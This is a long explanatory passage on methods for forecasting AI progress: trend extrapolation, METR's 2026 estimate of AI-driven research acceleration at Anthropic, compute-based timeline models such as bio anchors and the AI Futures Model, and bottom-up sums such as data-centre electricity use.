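A forecaster who knows nothing about a trend except its age can still put a probability on its survival. The rule, often called Lindy's law, assumes that the present is a random moment in the trend's life, as likely to fall in the first tenth as in the last. If the trend has lasted T years, the chance that it lasts at least another t years is then

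T / (T + t)

The reasoning is that a trend that has lasted T years survives another t years only if the share of its life already past is below T/(T + t), and that share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. When t equals T, the trend therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again. Astral Codex Ten dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes it seven years old and gives it a 22% chance of ending within two years.

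The chance that a trend which has lasted T years ends within the next t years is t/(T + t). This is almost what Laplace's rule gives in the semi-informative priors model, and both depend on which starting date the forecaster chooses. The rapid growth in training computation goes back to 2010, so by this formula the 16-year-old trend has an 11% chance of ending within two years. The faster progress that began in 2024 is only about two years old, so it has a 50% chance of ending in the same period.

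The rule also gives a very wide range. For a seven-year-old trend, the 80% interval for the remaining life runs from about nine months to 63 years. The rule assumes that the trend is observed at a random moment, which is doubtful because people tend to ask about a trend when it has become striking. A trend can also end by speeding up, as the seven-month doubling of time horizons did.

Where possible, studying what drives the growth is a better method. An epidemiologist who knows how many people can still catch a disease does not need to guess the ceiling from the case numbers. AI progress depends on money, chips, electricity, training data and research ideas, and money is the easiest of these to put a limit on. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold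 in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $100 billion a year by July 2026. Eightfold annual growth would take that revenue to $51 trillion by July 2029 and past the output of the world economy within another year. The growth rate must therefore fall before the end of the decade, though the arithmetic allows it to last through 2027.

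The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of developers' computing budgets. A developer that spends 1% of its computing on reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold without a bigger budget. Once the share reaches 50%, switching the rest to reinforcement learning would only double the amount, and after that it can grow no faster than the total budget.

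That slowdown had not shown up by October 2026 at Anthropic, the only company that outsiders have examined closely. METR looked at the company's algorithms, computing power and data and saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and has little confidence in its conclusion.

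Developers can also slow down on purpose. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. A coordinated slowdown would be a "broken leg" in Meehl's sense, an event that a statistical model doesn't account for, so a forecaster has to judge its probability separately.

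### The faster pace since 2024

The evidence for acceleration comes mostly from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score so that a saturated test does not end the series. Its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's analysis *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before.

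Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration by comparing how well eight kinds of curve predicted later data, which is a better method than seeing which curve fits best. Researchers fitted each curve to the early part of a series, scored its predictions for the following months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. They did this for the ECI, METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

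The first three series had sped up. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted them best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data do not determine a precise growth rate. Most of the eight curves could represent only steady or accelerating progress, so the exercise was a search for acceleration and would have been a poor way to find a plateau.

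WeirdML showed no acceleration, but it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained their models for such conditions. The series that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, so progress on other work may have accelerated less or not at all.

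A forecaster who accepts that progress has sped up still has to decide what kind of change it was. Suppose an index stands at 167 and has been rising by 15 points a year. In two years it will reach 197 if the latest model was a one-off jump, 227 if the pace has doubled for good, and 257 if the pace doubles now and doubles again after a year. All three cases can look alike in the first few months.

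### METR's estimate for Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published the first detailed outside estimate of whether progress inside a leading company had sped up again. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data and about 15 staff interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That earlier period begins at about the time the ECI sped up, so this would be a second acceleration.

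The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, known as AECI. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), or roughly two years of earlier progress in one year. This conversion assumes that a point gained near the top of the index represents as much progress as a point gained lower down.

METR's other calculations varied more than that interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the ratio ranged from 1.1, which is barely any acceleration, to 2.9 under different choices of analysis. The ratio is sensitive to both the earlier and the current slope. If scores now rise by 19 points a year, an earlier rate of 10 gives a ratio of 1.9, while an earlier rate of 13.5 gives 1.4. METR would not be surprised by a true figure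 near 1.3 or 3.

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would mean that 1.9 exaggerates the change. It also suggested that other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a less reliable guide to real progress. A single company can also improve faster than the field for a while by catching up with it.

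Much of the estimate depends on models that the public cannot use. According to The Indian Express, METR's data included three unreleased systems, codenamed Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in the newsletter thezvi that the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 about six weeks earlier estimated the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The document for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

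Public models show little sign of a second acceleration. By Epoch AI's figures, the best ECI score rose 17 points in 13 months, from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. At the earlier pace of 15 points a year, it would have risen about 16 points, and at 1.9 times that pace, about 31. Anthropic's internal models could still have improved faster, since a company finishes training a model before releasing it and may hold it back. If those models are as far ahead as the AECI scores suggest, the ECI should climb clearly above its old trend when Anthropic releases them.

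METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up. It attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but regards that number as very uncertain. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. In informal polls, employees' average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same factor.

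Infobae also lists METR's reasons the estimate could be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate general improvement, and Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, automating more of the research could speed up progress further.

Outsiders cannot settle these questions because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The index comparison is a calculation, but for the public METR's overall conclusion is more like a judgement-based estimate, since nobody else can rerun the reasoning. METR acknowledges that readers have to trust its judgement more than they should. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of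 Anthropic's models, and disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company.

Small differences in wording matter when the answer is close to a round number. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version stated this less confidently, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

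Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied the day METR published, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. He promised that Anthropic would release its own analysis of the pace within weeks.

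## Models that link several trends to a milestone

Extending the time horizon's trend to 2028 gives a number of hours. To date a milestone, a forecaster also needs a threshold, which is the value at which the milestone arrives, and a link, which is a reason to believe that a system that reaches the threshold can do what the milestone requires. Forecasters who agree about the trend can therefore expect the milestone at different dates. If one thinks AI can replace a company's programmers at a horizon of one month and another thinks it will take a horizon of three years, their thresholds are 5.2 doublings apart. If the horizon doubles every four months, their dates are 21 months apart.

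A structural model usually combines several trends, such as spending on chips, the price of computing and the efficiency of algorithms. It explicitly links these trends to a milestone and specifies the threshold for reaching it.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report (2020) was the best-known early model of this kind. Cotra treated computation as the main limit on AI and calculated a date in three steps.

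Cotra began with the computation required to train a transformative system. Nobody could measure this, so she used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. A human brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so in its first billion seconds (about 30 years) it performs 10²⁴. The nervous systems of all our ancestors performed about 10⁴¹ operations during evolution. Other anchors lie between these two and depend on what it would take to train an artificial network about as powerful as a brain. The extremes are 17 orders of magnitude apart, so Cotra weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them, which gave a probability for each level of computation. Developers have since used far more than 10²⁴ operations to train a single system without producing AGI, so the lowest anchor, to which Cotra had given little weight, was too low if taken literally.

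Next she estimated how much computation a developer could afford in each future year by multiplying the most that anyone would spend on training one system by the number of operations a dollar buys. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result, so they act as a further multiplier. The product of all three factors is called effective compute.

The last step is to find the year in which the two estimates meet. GPT-3, the most advanced system in 2020, had taken about 10²³ operations to train. If the requirement is R operations and effective compute grows by a factor g each year, the wait in years is

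log(R / 10²³) / log g

The chance that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is then the total probability assigned to requirements that developers can meet by that year. Cotra's median estimate was in the early 2050s.

### Which inputs held

That date now looks about twenty years too late, according to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* The retrospective credits Cotra with expecting progress to come mainly from more computation, which many of her critics did not expect. To find the error, it uses a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the assumptions of Cotra and a later modeller with Epoch AI's data.

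Cotra's growth rates for spending and the price of computing were close to what happened, but she didn't account for developers running each training job for longer. Her largest error was to assume that algorithms would become only about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI's figure is 200%, or a threefold improvement. Together with a 3.6-fold yearly rise in computation, this gives a 10.7-fold yearly rise in effective compute.

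The effect of that error depends on the other inputs. Suppose the requirement is 10³³ operations, ten orders of magnitude more than GPT-3 used. The table gives the year developers would reach it, starting from 2020.

| Yearly growth in computation | Algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year | Algorithms improve 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2044 | 2033 |
| 3.6-fold | 2035 | 2030 |

Using the wrong rate of algorithmic progress delays the forecast date by five years if computation grows 3.6-fold a year, and by eleven years if computation only doubles each year. A forecast that runs for decades has to assume that growth in spending will eventually slow, so an error about algorithmic progress has the largest effect in the forecast's later years.

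Cotra's main evidence about algorithms was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 until each performed as well as AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. The latest model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. The computation required had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. Cotra chose a slower rate because she reasoned that researchers had been able to work directly on a narrow task with a clear score, whereas a transformative system might require progress on several separate problems at once.

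The study's rate was about half the true one on a logarithmic scale, and Cotra's adjustment halved it again. Astral Codex Ten attributes the study's underestimate to its choice of task, matching AlexNet, which was easy by 2019. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between hard tasks and easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the improvements.

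Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input, and that the adjustment left "massive room for judgment". Because she published each input separately, Crox could find the faulty one, and a reader can replace it without rebuilding the model. Nobody can yet check the threshold, the amount of effective compute AGI requires, in the same way, because growth rates from 2020 to 2025 show only how fast effective compute rose.

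### The Direct Approach and Davidson's takeoff model

In 2023 Epoch AI published the Direct Approach, which keeps the calculation of affordable computation but replaces the biological anchors with measurements of language models. It uses a scaling law from a 2022 DeepMind study, a formula that relates a language model's error in predicting text to the computation and data used to train it. Epoch AI used this formula to estimate how much text a judge would have to read to tell a model's writing from a person's. It assumed that if the judge would need more text than a scientific paper contains, the model could do the scientific work as well as the person.

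Each word gives an ideal judge, on average, an amount of evidence equal to the model's avoidable error, which is its prediction error minus the lowest error any predictor could achieve. A judge who starts undecided needs ln 9 ≈ 2.2 units of evidence to be 90% sure. If the avoidable error is 0.001 units per word, the judge has to read about 2,200 words. People judge less efficiently, so Epoch AI multiplied the result by a slowdown factor. If that factor is 10, a human judge needs about 22,000 words, which is longer than most papers.

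Nobody has measured the slowdown factor, and the forecast is very sensitive to it. If the avoidable error falls in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.15, fooling the judge for ten times as many words takes about 10^(1/0.15), or nearly five million, times as much computation. The Direct Approach therefore avoids a guess about brains but requires one about readers. Epoch AI presented the result as an upper bound, since AI could transform science before it can imitate a whole paper. With the default settings, the median was about two decades earlier than Cotra's.

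Tom Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff, the period in which AI improves from roughly human ability to far beyond it, changes a different part of Cotra's calculation. In Cotra's model, effective compute grows at a rate that does not depend on how good AI has become. In Davidson's, AI takes over a growing share of AI research, which speeds up the growth of effective compute and brings further automation sooner. Suppose developers are eight orders of magnitude short of the threshold and gain one each year. They need eight years at a constant pace, but only six if automation doubles the pace halfway there.

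According to Astral Codex Ten, this feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The more realistic mechanism moved the date in the right direction but left the largest error in place, because Davidson's rate of algorithmic progress was also far too low.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, launched a more detailed model of this feedback in December 2025. In the AI Futures Model, AI first automates coding and then research taste, which is the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Three of its milestones matter here:

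- An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

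*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the model, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A significant part of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

The first version used METR's time horizon to set the threshold for an Automated Coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) revised two of its inputs in April. Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

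In a simple extrapolation from a one-hour horizon, reaching three years of work, at 2,000 hours a year, takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old doubling time and 50 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year removes 1.6 doublings and shortens the wait to 44 months at the new doubling time. The faster pace therefore saves about three times as much time as the lower threshold. Eli Lifland shortened his estimate of the doubling time to 4.5 months and moved his median from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

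Forty-four months after the release of Opus 4.6 is October 2029, more than a year later than Kokotajlo's new median. The AI Futures Model can give earlier dates because it allows growth to be superexponential, meaning each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less, 11 doublings take 27 months instead of 44, and even an unlimited number would take only 40 (4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + …). METR accepts that there is a good argument for eventual superexponential growth, because an AGI could arguably complete tasks of any length. But it notes that the model is highly sensitive to how fast the doublings shorten, and there is little data on this.

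### The uplift model, worked through

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways of setting the threshold, revenue and coding uplift. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The forecasters preferred it because they found it easier to say what uplift an Automated Coder would provide than what time horizon it would have. They also published a simple version with three inputs, for which Kokotajlo gave these medians:

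- Uplift is now 2, so engineers work twice as fast with AI as without it.
- An Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20.
- The quantity (uplift − 1) doubles every five months.

The model subtracts 1 because an uplift of 1 means AI gives no help. The remainder is the part that AI contributes, and it can grow exponentially from close to zero. It has to rise from 2 − 1 = 1 to 20 − 1 = 19, which takes log₂ 19 = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months at five months per doubling. Counting from mid-August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

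In general, the wait is

D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

where D is the doubling time, u is uplift now and U is the uplift needed. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | New value | Wait in months | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now | 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift now | 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now | 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
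| Uplift needed | 10 | 16 | December 2027 |
| Uplift needed | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time | 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time | 10 months | 42 | March 2030 |

The threshold is the hardest input to observe, but it matters least. The wait depends on the threshold's logarithm, so raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the median value in the full model, adds less than four months. A percentage change in the doubling time changes the whole wait by the same percentage.

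The evidence about current uplift leaves a gap of more than two and a half years between the earliest and latest dates. The AI Futures Project lists the figures that Kokotajlo considered. A METR study found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, the geometric mean of the answers was 4. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research as a whole, which includes tasks on which AI helps less than it does with coding.

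Subtracting 1 magnifies these differences. Uplifts of 1.04 and 1.2 both mean that AI helps a little, but the remainders of 0.04 and 0.2 differ by a factor of five, which adds almost a year to the forecast.

The doubling time also comes mostly from Anthropic's surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the amount above 1 rose from 0.25 to 3, or 3.6 doublings at about two months each. The later survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, which was well above the long-term trend in capability, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Employees may exaggerate how much AI helps them, but a constant exaggeration would affect the growth rate much less than the level. Another problem is that the earlier figure was a median among 30 of the company's heaviest users of its coding tool, while the later one was a geometric mean. Kokotajlo chose five months partly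 because Lifland and Greenblatt, whose opinions he respects, thought that growth was slower than the surveys implied.

The simple model is fully explicit, but its most influential inputs are judgements. Using METR's figure of 1.2 instead gives a date in 2029.

The full model replaces several of the constants with calculations. It derives the required uplift from how AI automates coding tasks of widely varying difficulty. The doubling time shortens as automation nears completion, and growth in effective compute depends on chips, human staff and the AI's own contribution. The August version also accounted for the time a company needs to train a new system before it can benefit from better algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

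Three people using the same model gave very different dates for an Automated Coder. Their final forecasts combine the model's output with their own adjustments, and all three assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
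| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |

### A test after three months

The model had its first hard test in November 2026, when it could be compared with METR's estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded from METR's figures that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. A simple calculation gives roughly the same result. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for about 80% of the 0.9 increase, AI adds 0.72, which makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

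In August, even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the three, implied less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7 by November. According to the August update, events were moving at 70% to 90% of the speed described in *AI 2027*, whereas an acceleration of 1.7 by November was five months ahead of that scenario.

This quantity differs from the coding uplift of 2 in the simple model. Progress also depends on computing power for experiments, so when staff work faster, research speeds up by a smaller factor than they do. For example, if progress rises with the square root of research labour, a 1.7-fold speedup requires 2.9 times as much labour.

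Others besides the forecasters were surprised. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Mowshowitz thinks the companies' own statements should have prepared people for a higher figure.

### Correcting the model by filtering

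To take account of the new estimate, Lifland and colleagues kept the model and its inputs but discarded the simulated futures that did not match. The model draws a value for every input from a probability distribution, calculates the future that follows, and repeats this many times. Some of those futures have little acceleration by November 2026 and a few have a lot. Keeping only the futures with an acceleration of 1.7 in that month gives a new distribution of dates and shows which input values are consistent with the estimate.

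In the runs that remained, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027, only three months away. The forecasters then added a second condition, an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026. The dates moved later because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the growth in most of the runs that reach 1.7 in November.

They compared the filtered model with several simpler extrapolations, most of which leave out any further speed-up from automation.

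| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Filtered model, acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

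The two dates for research taste differ because only one calculation allows for uncertainty about the inputs. The two dates for uplift per ECI point differ because they are based on different assumptions about whether AI was already speeding up research a year ago. If it was not, all of the acceleration has happened since then, so the date is earlier.

All the forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance before 2029. The forecasters also put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

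Filtering is quick and transparent, but it cannot repair a model with the wrong structure, because it only selects among futures the model can already produce. Here it depends on runs that the forecasters had considered very unlikely. Fewer than 40 in 1,000 simulated futures would have an acceleration of at least 1.7. Those few may match the estimate because of an extreme combination of inputs, while the real cause of the acceleration is something the model leaves out. Their dates for later milestones would then be unreliable.

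Filtering also treats the estimate as exact, although METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of only 1.3. A more cautious method weights each run by how likely METR would be to report its figure if that run were true. Suppose, for simplicity, that 4% of runs have an acceleration of 1.7 and the other 96% have 1.2. If METR's figure was 20 times as likely in the first group, the odds become 4 × 20 to 96, and the probability of 1.7 rises to 45%. If it was only five times as likely, the probability rises to 17%, whereas filtering would raise it to 100% in both cases.

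Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to choose between these cases. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Cotra also said the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

Lifland and colleagues considered both incorrect input values and flaws in the model's structure as explanations for the miss. They called this analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. One of their leading candidate explanations concerns coding AI that falls just short of an Automated Coder. That fits the model's history, since the December 2025 version had deliberately assumed smaller speed-ups before full automation. The change made the dates later, and the November observation suggests that it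 went too far. A forecaster who had given only a date could not have traced the miss to a particular assumption.

### Disputes about the revision

Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but thinks people have drawn too much from them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that growth in computing power for experiments probably caused some of the acceleration. METR had ruled out training computation as an important cause, but companies also use chips to test ideas on a smaller scale. If AI accounts for 40% of the increase instead of 80%, the AI-driven acceleration is about 1.4, which is much closer to what the August model predicted.

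Some evidence from other companies also points to slower progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. The tasks that AI completes there are much shorter than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. Naam's figures cover real work, unlike METR's tasks, but they include little from Anthropic, the company whose acceleration caused the revision. Naam's evidence and the evidence for faster progress could both be correct if Anthropic is ahead, or if AI is improving faster on well-specified tasks than on ordinary ones.

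In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the revision moves in the right direction but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility.

Tadepalli's other objection concerns the link between milestones. In the AI Futures Model, a Superhuman AI Researcher leads to TED-AI through further AI research, so any sign of faster research brings both dates forward. The chance of TED-AI before 2028 rose because the model assumes that faster AI research speeds up progress in every other field. People with longer timelines often reject that assumption, because they expect progress in other fields to depend on things that better researchers cannot quickly supply, such as data about how other jobs are done. METR studied only the automation of AI research,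 so its findings give these people no reason to change their minds about law, medicine or management.

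## Splitting a quantity into categories and adding them up

Timeline models mostly multiply their inputs, but many quantities that matter for AI are sums. The industry's revenue is the sum of each company's revenue, and a data centre's electricity use is the sum of what its servers, storage, networks and cooling use. A forecaster can predict such a total directly, or predict its parts and add them up, a process with four steps.

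1. Choose categories that do not overlap and that together cover the whole quantity.
2. Estimate each category from its own data, using whatever method suits it.
3. Add the estimates.
4. Forecast the total separately and compare the two results.

Mistakes are easiest to make when choosing the categories. Adding the electricity used by "cloud data centres" to that used by "AI data centres" counts many buildings twice, because cloud companies run AI systems. Leaving out a category makes the total too low, and this is hard to avoid in a long-range forecast because some categories do not exist yet. A 2015 list of the uses of computing would have had no entry for chatbots. An "other" category helps, but the forecaster has little data for estimating its size.

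The forecaster can use the final comparison to check both forecasts. If the parts add up to 150 and the trend in the total gives 110, at least one forecast rests on an assumption that the forecaster should recheck.

### Why adding the parts can help

One reason is that errors partly cancel. Suppose a quantity has four parts of 100 each, and the forecast of each part has a standard deviation of 20. If the errors are independent, some parts will come out too high and others too low. For *n* parts whose errors have standard deviation *s* and correlation ρ with one another, the standard deviation of the total is

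s × √(n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of the total | As a share of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 63 | 16% |
| 1 | 80 | 20% |

Adding more categories greatly reduces the error in the total only when the categories' errors are close to independent. If those errors had a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand equal categories would leave an error of about 14%. AI forecasts tend to have correlated errors, as they did in FRI's tournament.

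Even when errors in the parts partly cancel, the sum can be less accurate than a direct forecast of the total. A direct forecast with a standard deviation of 50 would be less accurate than the sum if the four parts' errors were independent, but more accurate if those errors had a correlation of 0.5.

The other reason is that a total doesn't show how fast its parts are growing. Suppose a quantity of 100 consists of 90 that grows by 10% a year and 10 that doubles every year. The total grows by 19% in the first year, so someone who looks only at the total might extrapolate that rate.

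| Year | Slow part | Fast part | Actual total | Total at 19% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 99 | 20 | 119 | 119 |
| 3 | 120 | 80 | 200 | 169 |
| 5 | 145 | 320 | 465 | 239 |

By the fifth year the total is growing by 59% a year, although neither part's growth rate has increased. A forecaster who sees a total accelerate should check whether its composition has changed before looking for a new cause.

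Splitting makes the forecast depend heavily on the fast-growing part. If that part doubles for only two years and then slows to 10% growth, the total reaches 198 in year five. Extrapolating the total gives 239, about 20% too high, while extrapolating the parts and adding them up gives 465, more than double the true figure. Small, fast-growing categories usually have the shortest records, so the growth rate that most affects the forecast is often estimated from the least data.

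### Data-centre electricity

Forecasts of data centres' electricity use show both the value and the limits of splitting a total into categories. According to AGCI's *March 2020 Research Review* (2020), nobody compiles official global statistics on this use, so researchers have to estimate even past use with models.

Demand for computing grew very fast in the 2010s, and some forecasters expected electricity use to rise with it. Quartz's *How much energy do data centers really use* describes a prominent 2017 projection that data centres could cause more emissions than aviation or shipping by 2020 and use more than a fifth of the world's energy by 2030.

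*Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet et al., 2020) estimated data centres' energy use from the bottom up, accounting for the efficiency of their computing equipment and cooling systems. Data Center Knowledge, a trade publication, reports the result as 205 terawatt-hours in 2018, or about 1% of the world's electricity. That was only 6% more than in 2010. AGCI reports that the number of "compute instances", a measure of how many applications the world's servers run, rose more than sixfold over the same period.

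These figures imply that electricity use per instance fell by more than 80% in eight years, or about a fifth each year. A forecaster who scaled up the 2010 total of about 193 terawatt-hours in proportion to the number of instances would have predicted about 1,160 for 2018, more than five times Masanet and colleagues' estimate. Much of the reduction came from companies moving their computing from their own old, inefficient data centres to newer ones run by cloud providers. A forecast that treats all data centres as one category cannot represent that move.

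The bottom-up estimate is also easy to inspect, because *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (Koomey, 2020) links to the spreadsheet behind it.

But careful researchers can add up the parts and get very different totals. *How much energy do data centers use* describes a review of 258 estimates from 46 publications, which found only two research groups with credible global models. For 2020, one group estimated a total of 196 terawatt-hours and the other estimated 400. That gap is much larger than the 6% growth that Masanet and colleagues found over eight years. A constant percentage error in their totals would not affect their growth figure, but comparing one group's figure for 2010 with the other's for 2020 would show a doubling that might not have happened.

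Data centres' electricity use began to rise again after the flat period. In its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency estimated that it had grown by roughly 12% a year, to about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024. The agency counted servers with specialised chips, which mostly run AI, separately from conventional servers, and projected that electricity use would grow by 30% a year in the AI servers and 9% a year in the conventional ones. If the total kept growing by 12% a year, it would reach about 820 terawatt-hours in 2030. The agency's central projection, which allows for the faster growth of AI, was about 945.

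That difference of 15% is much smaller than the one in the invented example, partly because AI was already a sizeable share of the total by 2024. Separating AI servers would have mattered more in 2018, when they used little electricity. Bren School's *Researchers have developed the most detailed model to date* reports that Masanet and colleagues warned against complacency even though energy use had been flat. Their categories explained the 2010s well, but a forecaster who extrapolated each category's efficiency gains would have missed the most important change of the following decade.

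### Adding orders of magnitude

Forecasters can also use addition when a quantity is a product of several factors, by adding the factors' orders of magnitude. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner added up the orders of magnitude he expected AI to gain from more computation and better algorithms, then compared the total with the gains between earlier generations of language models.

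Suppose the computation used to train leading systems grows fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. If algorithms also become three to six times as efficient each year, they add another 0.5 to 0.8. The total is 1.2 to 1.5 orders of magnitude, so effective compute grows 15- to 30-fold a year.

The two ends of the range differ by only 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, but that difference compounds to a factor of 16 over four years.

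If four equal parts each have an independent error of 20%, their total has an error of 10%. Multiplying four factors with the same errors gives a product with an error of roughly 40%, because percentage errors accumulate in multiplication. Splitting a product into factors therefore improves a forecast only if the forecaster knows the factors much better than the product.

### When one part depends on another

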